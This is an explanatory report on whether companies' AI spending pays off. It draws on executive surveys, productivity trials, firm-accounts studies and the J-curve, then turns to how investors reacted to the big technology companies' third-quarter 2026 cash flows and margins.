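The missing revenue may also never arrive. If the reported gain of 1.8% was real and only 0.6% reached revenue or staffing, firms realised about a third of it. Employees may have used some of the rest to work less hurriedly or to do tasks that no customer pays for. Cost savings outside the payroll, which the formula ignores, could explain part of the gap, but the executives reported little effect on costs. Some executives may have been too optimistic about output per worker, which most firms do not measure. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The implied 0.6% is an estimate too, because executives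 had to judge how much of their revenue growth was due to AI.

Firms' reasons for investing may indicate where revenue gains come from. In 2025, implied gains were about 0.8 percentage points higher at firms that considered product development a very important reason, and similarly higher at those that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs showed no clear difference. These are correlations, and the measure favours projects aimed at revenue, but they suggest that a business case based on saved hours may overlook some firms' largest gains.

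Neither survey measures return on investment, because neither compares the gain with the cost. For a typical firm, the gain needed to repay its AI budget is too small for these surveys to detect. Suppose a firm with $46 million of revenue spends $35,000 on AI and keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. It breaks even if AI raises sales by $350,000, or 0.76%. The lowest positive answer in the CFO questionnaire was "1 to 5%", so an executive whose firm had just broken even on AI would have chosen "little to no change". If AI raised sales by 1.8%, the firm would gain $82,800 in profit, an ROI of 137%.

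Many firms have spent so little on AI that they could break even without noticing, so a finding that most firms see no effect does not mean that most lose money on it.

### Surveys by firms that sell AI advice

Consulting firms ask more directly about money. The best-known recent surveys are PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), Boston Consulting Group's *AI Radar 2026* and Deloitte's *AI ROI* (2025).

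| Survey | Who answered | What the firm asked about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories | Whether AI had raised revenue or lowered costs in the past year | 12% reported both |
| Boston Consulting Group (BCG) | About 2,400 executives, including 640 chief executives | Planned AI spending, and whether it would continue without a payoff in the next year | Spending of about 1.7% of revenue; 94% would continue |
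| Deloitte | 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East | How long a typical AI use takes to earn a satisfactory return | Most often two to four years |

PwC's 12% includes only chief executives who reported both higher revenue and lower costs from AI, so it excludes those whose firms gained a great deal of revenue but saw no change in costs. In the same survey, 30% reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs. Subtracting the 12% who appear in both groups leaves 44% with at least one benefit and 56% with neither. The share reporting a return is therefore 12% or 44%, depending on whether a return must include both benefits.

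Even 44% is four times the share of firms that reported any productivity effect to Yotzov and colleagues. Firms can more easily answer yes to PwC's question, since saving on software or contractors lowers costs without raising sales per employee. Chief executives who answer a consulting firm's global survey may also run larger and more international companies than the typical firm in a central bank's panel. PwC didn't ask how large the gain was or whether it exceeded the firm's spending, so 44% is not the share of firms with a positive ROI.

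BCG's figures are for what companies planned to spend. The planned 1.7% of revenue was about double the previous year's 0.8%. For a firm with $46 million of revenue, 1.7% would be $782,000, or 22 times the median budget that CFOs reported in the American survey. Both results can be accurate because BCG surveyed mostly large companies, while most American firms are small and have barely started spending on AI. Using 1.7% as a benchmark for a company with 118 employees would greatly overestimate normal spending.

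The 94% who say they would continue without a payoff in the next year may be confident in AI, but they could equally expect a long wait or fear falling behind. Their answer suggests that one year of disappointing results would not lead many of these companies to cut their AI budgets, though they may act differently from how they answered.

That patience looks reasonable given Deloitte's finding that only 6% of respondents reported a satisfactory return in under a year. By comparison, companies usually expect a technology investment to produce one within seven to twelve months. "Satisfactory" is a looser standard than the payback period, since one executive may be satisfied before a project breaks even and another only well after.

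PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, published in August 2026, found a longer payback of five to six years at large firms. The respondents and questions differ, so this does not show that returns got slower. An executive's answer may also depend on whether they are thinking of one project or all the company's AI spending. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on AI in the first year, $2 million in the second and $4 million in the third, and each dollar brings in 40 cents a year, starting the year after it is spent. Each project pays for itself after two and a half years of returns. But after three years the firm has spent $7 million and received only $1.6 million, and if it keeps doubling its spending, the whole programme never breaks even.

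PwC, BCG and Deloitte all earn fees from helping companies with AI, which gives them a reason to publish surveys that make AI look important. This doesn't bias the reported return in one direction, because a high return encourages clients to invest and a low one encourages them to pay for help. Their usual advice, that successful companies have better foundations or more committed leaders, resembles a sales pitch more than the numbers do. The same caution applies to Gartner's survey on tracking returns, since Gartner also sells research and advice.

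The economists do not sell AI services, and the central banks' staff verify respondents' identities. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors. Their own American and British respondents are unpaid and take part partly to maintain their relationship with the central bank. These respondents are therefore more likely to be who they say they are, but they still have to guess what effect AI has had.

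### The claim that 95% of AI pilots return nothing

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, claims that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. This is the most widely repeated figure on AI returns. Headlines changed it to say that 95% of AI pilots fail, which is a different claim and does not follow from the report's numbers.

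From January to June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 questionnaires from senior leaders at four industry conferences. They then estimated how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tool | 80% | 60% |
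| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented it successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the 5% in the last column. Most of those organisations, 80% of the total, never ran a pilot, so the 95% is not a failure rate for pilots. Of the 20% that did pilot a specialised tool, a quarter succeeded and about three in four had not yet made it work. For general chatbots, four in five organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

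The 95% figure depends just as much on how the researchers defined success. They counted a specialised tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. They relied on these reports and did not check company accounts. An organisation counted among the 95% if it had never measured the effect or if its interviewee did not know of one. The evidence therefore shows only that nobody at these organisations reported a large return, which is a much weaker claim than "zero return".

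The report's method section also describes measuring the effect on returns six months after a pilot. A project that took two to four years to pay off, which Deloitte found typical, would look like a failure at that point, even if its eventual return was large.

The sample is too small and too selective for a precise percentage. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three companies, so interviewing a couple of different companies could have doubled the success rate. People who attend industry conferences don't represent all companies, and the researchers describe their figures as only directionally accurate. Project NANDA also has an interest in the subject because it develops technology for networks of AI agents. The report attributes most failures to tools that don't learn from feedback and recommends agents that do.

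The 95% figure measures something different from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which 89% of firms saw no productivity effect, so the survey does not confirm it. If a company with 2,000 staff gives a tool to a department of 20 and it makes them 10% more productive, the pilot has succeeded, but the gain across the whole company is 0.1%, which no executive would notice. Both figures support the narrower conclusion that in 2025 AI had rarely changed the results of an entire company.

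### How weighting and dates change the numbers

Surveys that ask similar questions at the same time can get different answers. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three American figures from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, while the Atlanta Fed, whose survey supplied the American data for *Firm Data on AI*, found that about 78% did. The third figure is the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs, about 41%. The Census Bureau gives every firm equal weight, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees, so one executive's "yes" at a large bank counts for tens of thousands of people.

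The American, British and German productivity results use the same weighting by employment, so the American firms with no effect employ 91% of the workers in the weighted sample. This weighting suits studies of the economy, but a small business that wants to know how many of its peers have gained from AI needs a count of firms.

Timing is a bigger limitation, because executives in both of the economists' surveys answered before companies had used the models and agents of 2026. Their views were already changing quickly. When British firms were asked the same questions in early 2025 and again around the end of the year, the share using AI rose from 61% to 71%, the expected three-year productivity gain from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the expected loss of jobs from 0.8% to 1.4%.

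Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year from 2026. The CFO Survey asked about AI again in the first quarter of 2026. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reported in *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* that the earlier trends had continued, with more investment, higher expected productivity gains and little sign of substantial job losses. Only a few months had passed since the earlier results, so this is a weak test of what newer agents have done.

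Evidence from later in the year suggests wider use but is less informative about returns. Census data charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) show AI use rising steadily from February to October among firms of every size, reaching 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives also increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity improvements to investors on earnings calls. These remarks are less reliable than answers to a confidential survey, because executives who have spent heavily on AI want shareholders to believe it is working.

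The gains are still hard to see in national figures. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on American productivity growth had been small so far, and attributed the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They published the paper in November but finished most of the analysis in June, so it too covers little of the period in which companies have used the latest agents.

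## What trials and company accounts show, and why gains shrink before they reach profit

Executives can only estimate what AI has done for their firms. Researchers have tried to measure it by comparing people who use AI with people who do not, or by matching firms' use of AI to their accounts. The first kind of study usually finds large gains on single tasks, while the second finds smaller and less certain gains for whole companies.

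### Trials on single tasks

Early studies tested chatbots and autocomplete. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents at a software company and found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% for novices, according to the summary in *Position* (2026). The assistant probably passed the best agents' habits on to the newest ones, so it helped experienced staff less. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found signs that AI can even disrupt top performers' workflows. A firm with an experienced team is therefore likely to gain less than the average.

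Programmers have taken part in more trials than most other workers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each experiment gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Counting tasks can also exaggerate a gain, because developers can split the same work into more pieces.

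METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, avoided the counting problem in a 2025 trial, which METR (2026) has since followed up. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the developers had forecast a time saving of 20–24%, as *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) notes. Staff estimates can therefore be wrong even about whether a tool saves time.

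That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

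Both of the newer ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part.

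Developers can distort a trial's result a lot by withholding even a few tasks. If AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks they submit and 50% on the one-fifth they withhold, the trial will show a 5% saving when the true average is 14%. Consistent with this, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a saving of 6% across METR's sample but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, though the trial can't establish by how much.

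The best evidence on newer agents comes from a much larger study without random assignment. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three at each stage, from the code itself to software ready for users.

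| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A manager would report a gain of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases. Releases do not directly measure revenue either. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown, but total use of them in the three months after launch had not increased in any of the four.

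A developer might adopt an agent just before starting a big project, in which case some of the extra activity would have happened anyway. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been equally active a year earlier, and they ran the same test on coding tools without AI. Matching can't account for plans known only to the developer. But a big project would probably increase every measure in the table, so it doesn't easily explain why code grew so much more than releases. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which matters more to most firms that use AI.

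### What company accounts show

Company accounts cover everything a firm does, but firms choose whether to use AI. Two firms might earn $220,000 and $200,000 per employee before either uses AI. If only the first adopts it, a simple comparison will show that AI users are 10% more productive, even if the tool does nothing.

French firms that use AI seem to be more productive mainly because already productive firms choose it. This is a finding by Calvino and Fontanelli (2026), as reported in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026). Firms that develop AI themselves were an exception. Their own systems may suit them better than bought ones, but these firms also have unusually skilled staff, so it is hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of the staff.

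Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to remove this selection from data on about 12,000 firms in the European Union. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar investment, management and finance. They then replaced the European firm's own adoption decision with the American firms' rate of AI adoption, which the quality of the European firm's management can't affect. They estimated that AI raises labour productivity by 4%, with the largest gains at medium and large firms and no loss of jobs in the short run.

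The method fails if something else, such as a worldwide boom in one kind of product, raises both American adoption and European productivity. The comparison also uses only about 800 American firms, and the survey question counts big data analytics as well as AI. The 4% is therefore decent evidence that this broad group of technologies helps, but not an estimate for chatbots or agents.

A 4% gain in productivity does not mean a 4% gain in profit. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the higher productivity to more capital per worker, and workers at the adopting firms also earn higher wages. If an employee produces $100,000 of value a year, a 4% gain is worth $4,000. If the extra equipment and software cost $2,000 a year and the employee's pay rises by $1,500, the firm keeps $500.

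American factories had a worse start. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, together with yearly performance data. Their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that 22.8% of plants used AI in 2021. This was mostly before generative AI, so the technology was closer to cameras that spot faulty parts than to an office assistant.

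Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including equipment as well as labour, was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of extra AI use. That is roughly the difference between an average plant and a clearly above-average user. If better plants choose AI, that would normally make its effect look better than it is, so a loss is more convincing than a gain of the same size would be.

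To deal with selection more directly, McElheran and colleagues used differences in whether a shortage of AI skills had kept plants from adopting AI. The estimated productivity loss then grew to about 44%. They stress that this applies only to plants whose decision depended on those skills, not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted AI anyway. A loss of nearly half is hard to believe for ordinary plants, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

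The early adopters that survived grew faster between 2017 and 2021. Each standard deviation of extra AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity at younger plants. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while overall manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. But the data do not include the year each plant adopted AI, and the performance figures end in 2022, so nobody can tell from them when the losses turned into gains.

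The most recent study, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), covers America's largest listed companies. Yu, Fleming and colleagues had an AI model read 510 companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025 and score their use of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply embedded in the business). They compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of permanent advantages such as a strong brand. The table gives their estimates for companies outside the technology sector, relative to a score of 1. Only the figures in bold are statistically distinguishable from zero.

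| AI score | Net profit margin | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2: exploring | −1.7 points | **−4%** |
| 3: using AI in some products or processes | **−2.7 points** | **−4%** |
| 4: in production, with expected financial results | +2.4 points | −1% |
| 5: deeply embedded | **+12.6 points** | 0% |

Margins fall and then rise, but revenue per employee never rises above its starting level. If AI had raised the margin by 12.6 points without raising revenue per employee, it would have had to cut costs by an eighth of revenue, which seems too much for the AI of those years. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector reached the top score, so a few unusual companies could have produced the result. When Yu and colleagues also allowed for good and bad years in each sector, the early dip was no longer statistically significant, but the gain at the top score remained.

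The scoring system may also create part of the pattern. To get a 5, a company has to describe AI as a core part of its "strategy and financial performance", and a company whose AI projects had failed would be unlikely to do that. If a new chief executive cut costs and introduced AI in the same year, AI would get credit for the effects of both. Yu and colleagues say that their results are correlations and do not show what AI caused.

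The studies are also hard to reconcile because "using AI" means different things across them. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of firms and found that only four recorded what the AI was used for. Across the literature, the estimated effects on productivity are positive but small on average, and they vary widely. An average that combines a bank's fraud detection with a shop's chatbot is of little use for estimating what either one earned.

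### Where the gains go

The simplest reason for the gap between trials and accounts is that a task is only part of a job. If AI cuts the time for a task by 30%, and the task takes up 20% of an employee's working time, the tool frees

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6% of working time

If an AI tool cuts a task from 8 hours to 5.6 in a 40-hour week, it frees 2.4 hours. If only half of the firm's staff do this task, the saving is 3% of the firm's working time. If pay makes up 40% of revenue, that time is worth 1.2% of revenue before the firm pays for the tool. Even a tool that did the whole task instantly would free only 20% of those employees' time.

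This also explains why early results can mislead a firm that extends a tool to everyone. A legal department might first give a drafting tool that cuts time on contracts by 30% to people who spend 60% of their time on them, saving 18% of their total time. Colleagues who spend 10% of their time on contracts would save only 3%. Agyekum (2026, *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*) argues that economy-wide forecasts contain a similar error when they apply the gains of the most exposed early adopters to everyone else.

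Faster work also has to pass through the next step. If a software team writes 10 features a week and its reviewers can check 12, doubling the writing speed to 20 raises the number of finished features only to 12. The other eight join a queue. Real teams have some flexibility, because reviewers can skim or developers can help them. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, on a scale where 0 means that one can't replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model with one human step, where code and review matter equally and both start at 1,

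Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If review stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it beyond that.

The low number of releases doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck, because some of the extra code may be padding or of little value. A firm can find out by checking whether finished work is waiting for reviewers. If it is, another coding tool will mostly lengthen the queue. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises finding where people spend too much of their time and seeing whether AI can help there.

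Even when nothing blocks the work, the firm may not use the time it has saved. If each employee saves 6% of their time, a firm needs a team of about 17 who can take over each other's work before it can do without one hire. Otherwise the saved time may go into longer breaks, more careful work or extra meetings. Danish data that Agyekum cites show only small effects of chatbots on workers' hours and earnings, which fits the idea that much of the saved time stays within the working day.

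Paying staff by output gives them a reason to use the time AI saves, but then the firm may not keep the gain. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial at Alibaba with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle. Alibaba paid them for each of these chats, whether or not the agent did the work. A worker who handles more chats earns more, but Alibaba's labour cost per chat stays the same until it lowers the rate.

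Checking the output can use up much of the saving too. Let T be the time a task takes by hand, d the time to get a draft from AI, c the time to check it, and p the share of drafts that are so bad that the employee has to start again. AI saves time on average only if

d + c + p × T < T

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. If an AI draft takes 5 minutes, checking it takes 15 and one draft in five has to be redone by hand, the average is 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes, a saving of 47%. If checking takes 30 minutes and two drafts in five fail, the average is 59 minutes, a saving of only one minute. The second case is more likely for experts who work on complicated systems they know well, such as the developers in METR's first trial. Better models produce fewer failed drafts, but they reduce checking time only if employees trust them enough to check less.

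These four losses reduce the firm's own gains in output or cost, but competition can take away the profit even when those gains are large. Suppose several accounting firms charge $100 for a tax return that costs them $80 to prepare. One of them uses AI to lower its cost to $76, and its profit rises from $20 to $24. Then its rivals do the same, and competition pushes the price down to $96. Every firm earns $20 again, and customers save $4. A firm that never adopted AI would now earn only $16, so the investment was worth $4 per tax return to each firm even though no firm's profit is higher than before.

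Shermatov and colleagues found something similar among makers of medical devices. They identified AI products from the American regulator's clearance records, which show what a firm has brought to market rather than just what it says about AI. To limit the effect of selection, they modelled which firms would launch such devices, using factors such as patents, publications and distance to AI research centres. The firms with AI devices had higher labour productivity, but the effect on profit margins was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Shermatov and colleagues think rivals' devices are driving down prices. The cost of developing the devices could also have held margins down.

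Falling prices can also keep researchers from seeing a productivity gain. If each employee produces 4% more and the price falls by 4%, revenue per employee hardly changes. The study of S&P 500 companies would therefore miss gains that companies passed on to customers through lower prices.

A firm is more likely to keep its gain if rivals can't copy what produced it. Castellacci gives the example of the consulting firm KPMG, which applied an AI assistant from the software company SAP to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but they can't buy those records. At KPMG, coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day.

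### The productivity J-curve

Firms often have to reorganise before AI can raise their output, so they pay before they benefit. Their productivity may dip and then climb above its starting point, forming a J-shaped curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021 how measurement alone can produce such a curve, because reorganisation is an investment that official statistics and company accounts mostly don't count as one.

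A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce $20 million of goods a year. For the first two years of an AI project, 10 of them stop their normal work to clean up data, retrain colleagues and rewrite procedures.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees doing normal work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods sold per year | $20m | $18m | $22m |
| Measured output per employee | $200,000 | $180,000 | $220,000 |
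| Output per employee, with reorganisation counted as output | $200,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |

The last line values the reorganisation at the $2 million of goods a year that the firm gave up for it. Counted this way, productivity never fell, because the 10 employees were producing something useful that the firm didn't sell. From the third year, measured productivity is too high. The new procedures help to produce the extra $2 million but aren't counted among the firm's assets, so the firm seems to produce more from the same inputs.

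Wages reduce profit immediately, while the cost of equipment is spread over time, so two firms that invest the same amount in AI can report very different margins depending on how much of the money goes into retraining.

McElheran and colleagues found that the early losses in American factories were real, not just a measurement problem. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. Giving up a good routine isn't an investment, and the plant may never recover the lost output. Young firms had fewer such routines to disrupt, and their losses were smaller.

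A plant's own figures can also understate the return to the company. In companies that used AI at some plants, labour productivity at the other plants was about 40% higher, according to one estimate. That estimate uses the same kind of method as the 44% loss, so its size calls for the same caution. But if one plant tests a system and the others learn from its mistakes, the company should count the results at all its plants before deciding whether the project paid.

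### How to tell a delay from a return that never comes

The J-curve is convenient for executives because they can use it to present any loss as the start of a gain. It is useful only if some result would count as evidence against it.

For the economy as a whole, the most informative test would group firms by the year they adopted AI and follow each group for several years. If returns are only delayed, firms that adopted in 2023 should do better in their third year than in their first, and 2024 adopters should follow the same path a year later. If returns never come, productivity would stay flat or low however long firms had used AI. Agyekum has designed tests of this kind for Canadian company data, which would show whether gains dip, rise or level off after adoption, but so far he has tried them only on simulated firms.

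Such a study has to keep the failures in the data. Suppose 100 plants adopt AI, 60 eventually gain 4%, and the other 40 lose 10% and close. The survivors' average is +4%, which looks like a successful J-curve, but the average for all 100 is −1.6%. The later gains McElheran and colleagues found apply only to plants that survived. Yu and colleagues group companies by how deeply they use AI, not how long they have used it, so their curve can't show how results change over time.

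Managers at a single firm can set a date in advance for judging whether delay still explains a missing gain. In the invented example, the reorganisation ends after the second year. If all 100 employees are back at their normal work in the fourth year and still produce $200,000 each, delay is no longer a good explanation. If the 10 employees are still reorganising, the return may still come, but the project has become more expensive than planned. Waiting also raises the return the firm needs. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain that arrives three years late has to be about a third larger to be worth the same today.

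Measurements taken along the way can show whether waiting is likely to help:

| Time per task | Cost per finished product | Profit margin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | The tool saves no time once staff have checked its output |
| Falls | No change | No change | A bottleneck or unused time, which the firm may still be able to fix |
| Falls | Falls | No change | Lower prices have passed the gain to customers |

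Only a firm in the second row has much reason to be patient, and only if it is addressing the bottleneck or the unused time. A firm in the third row has already had its productivity gain, and waiting probably won't raise its margin. Dropping the tool would still be a mistake, because the firm's costs would rise again while its rivals' prices stayed low.

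## How investors press companies over margins and cash flow

Investors influence a company mostly by buying and selling its shares, and rarely tell it what to cut. The share price affects managers' pay, how cheaply the company can raise money and how likely unhappy shareholders are to campaign against it. AI spending could therefore lead to cuts elsewhere even if no investor asked for them. Third-quarter 2026 results are a useful test because three of the four largest builders spent more cash than they brought in.

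### Forecasts and guidance

Analysts at banks and research firms forecast each company's revenue and profit, and data companies average these forecasts into a consensus. Each company influences its consensus by publishing its own forecast, called guidance. In July, Meta (2026) told investors to expect third-quarter revenue of $61–64 billion. By October the consensus was $63.3 billion, near the top of that range, and Meta reported $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

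Investors react mainly to the difference between the result and the forecast:

Surprise = (actual − forecast) ÷ forecast

Meta's revenue was about 2% above the consensus forecast. Alphabet's revenue of $127.6 billion was only 0.3% below the consensus, but its earnings per share were $2.12, 30% below the consensus of $3.02. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) attributes the earnings miss to Alphabet's paper loss on its shareholdings. That loss was about 70 cents a share before tax, which is most of the 90-cent gap.

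Big investors may also hope for more than the published consensus, so a company that beats it could still disappoint them. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, easily beating the consensus of $28.8 billion. But Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, said institutional investors had been looking for growth of over 115%, which would have meant revenue of about $32.5 billion.

A small surprise can move the share price a lot because the price depends on many years of future cash. A simple formula for a company's value is

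Value = next year's free cash flow ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect the cash flow to grow forever. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the company is worth 25 times next year's free cash flow. If bad news lowers expected growth to 4.5%, the company is worth 22.2 times that cash flow, or 11% less. The formula doesn't work for a company whose cash flow will be negative next year, but such a company's value depends even more on the distant future.

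Raising the required return, r, from 9% to 9.5% has the same effect on a share's price as lowering the expected growth rate, g, by half a point, so higher interest rates can also push share prices down. *Stocks Rise on Big Amazon Earnings Beat* (Venema, 2026) reports that yields on long-term US government bonds reached their highest level since 2007 on July 31. In late October, Federal Reserve officials were discussing further rate increases.

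### Share prices after the third-quarter results

The table shows the companies' results and how their share prices changed on the first full trading day afterwards. 王 collected the free cash flow figures and notes that the companies do not define the measure identically. Alphabet's margin is an estimate based on its operating profit growth.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
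|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 13.9% | About 32% | 20% | 49.7% |
| Operating margin a year earlier | 9.7% | 30.5% | 40% | About 49% |
| Free cash flow | −$33.5bn | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn | +$18.6bn |
| Share price | −1.4% | −12.6% | −7% | −0.2% |

Margins rose at three of the four companies, so "margin pressure" poorly describes their investors' concern. AI spending affected cash flow much more clearly. Fitzgerald put the four companies' combined free cash flow for the previous twelve months at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

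Meta's margin halved mostly because of a charge unrelated to AI. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that the company recorded $9.89 billion for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have been $22.88 billion and the margin about 35%. The remaining five-percentage-point drop came from other costs, which grew 36% while revenue grew 26%. AI probably accounts for much of that, though Meta's costs also include virtual reality and ordinary operations.

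The decline in Meta's free cash flow is easier to connect to AI. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $14.1 billion for the last quarter of 2025. It was $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $0.8 billion in the second. In the third quarter, capex of $34.9 billion exceeded operating cash flow of $32.8 billion.

Free cash flow alone doesn't explain the share price moves. Amazon had by far the largest outflow, but its shares fell much less than Alphabet's. Each company also had other news that could have affected its shares.

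Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day, Chittum reported, roughly 55 times the cash it had burned in the quarter. Investors must have been reacting to more than the cash burn, and advertising is the obvious candidate. Search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, a shortfall of about $1.7 billion. Google Cloud's revenue beat expectations by enough to make up the difference, but search is the older business that helps pay for the new data centres. Analysts quoted by MarketWatch thought investors feared competition from ChatGPT and Meta's Muse. The negative cash flow included a $5.2 billion payment for a European Union fine and the cost of stockpiling chips for sale.

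Alphabet's July results are a clearer test of how investors react to spending. Revenue was 2.2% above the consensus and earnings were well above it, but the shares dipped after free cash flow turned negative and Alphabet raised its capex forecast (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). Worry about cash produced only a dip when results were good, so weak advertising probably explains a large part of October's record fall.

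**Amazon** shares fell about 7% in the hours after its results, when trading is thin, but closed only 1.4% lower the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% that day as Intel's shares dropped by more than a quarter and oil rose above $100 a barrel. To separate a company's own news from the market's, researchers often subtract one return from the other:

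Abnormal return = −1.4% − (−2.9%) = +1.5 percentage points

By this measure, investors reacted slightly favorably to Amazon's results. But the index contains other companies that spend heavily on AI, so subtracting its return removes some of the effect under study. Amazon had also dropped 4.3% the day before, as Alphabet's shares plunged, according to closing prices in StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026). Some investors may already have sold Amazon because of what they learned from Alphabet.

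Some of Amazon's bad news was unrelated to data centres. Its advertising grew more slowly than analysts expected, and its profit forecast for the holiday quarter was low. The Prime Day sale fell in the third quarter in 2025 but mostly in the second in 2026, a shift that Amazon said took about four percentage points off revenue growth.

Meta shares rose more than 5% right after its results but ended the next day 7% lower. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, thinks investors were growing wary of its spending. The company had raised the bottom of its capex range and given no figure for 2027, saying only that it expected to keep "investing aggressively". On the day of the results, a judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, but that news came out hours before the shares rose, so it is a poor explanation for the later fall.

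Microsoft shares gained as much as 4% in late trading but lost all of it the next day, even though the company had beaten forecasts and was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow.

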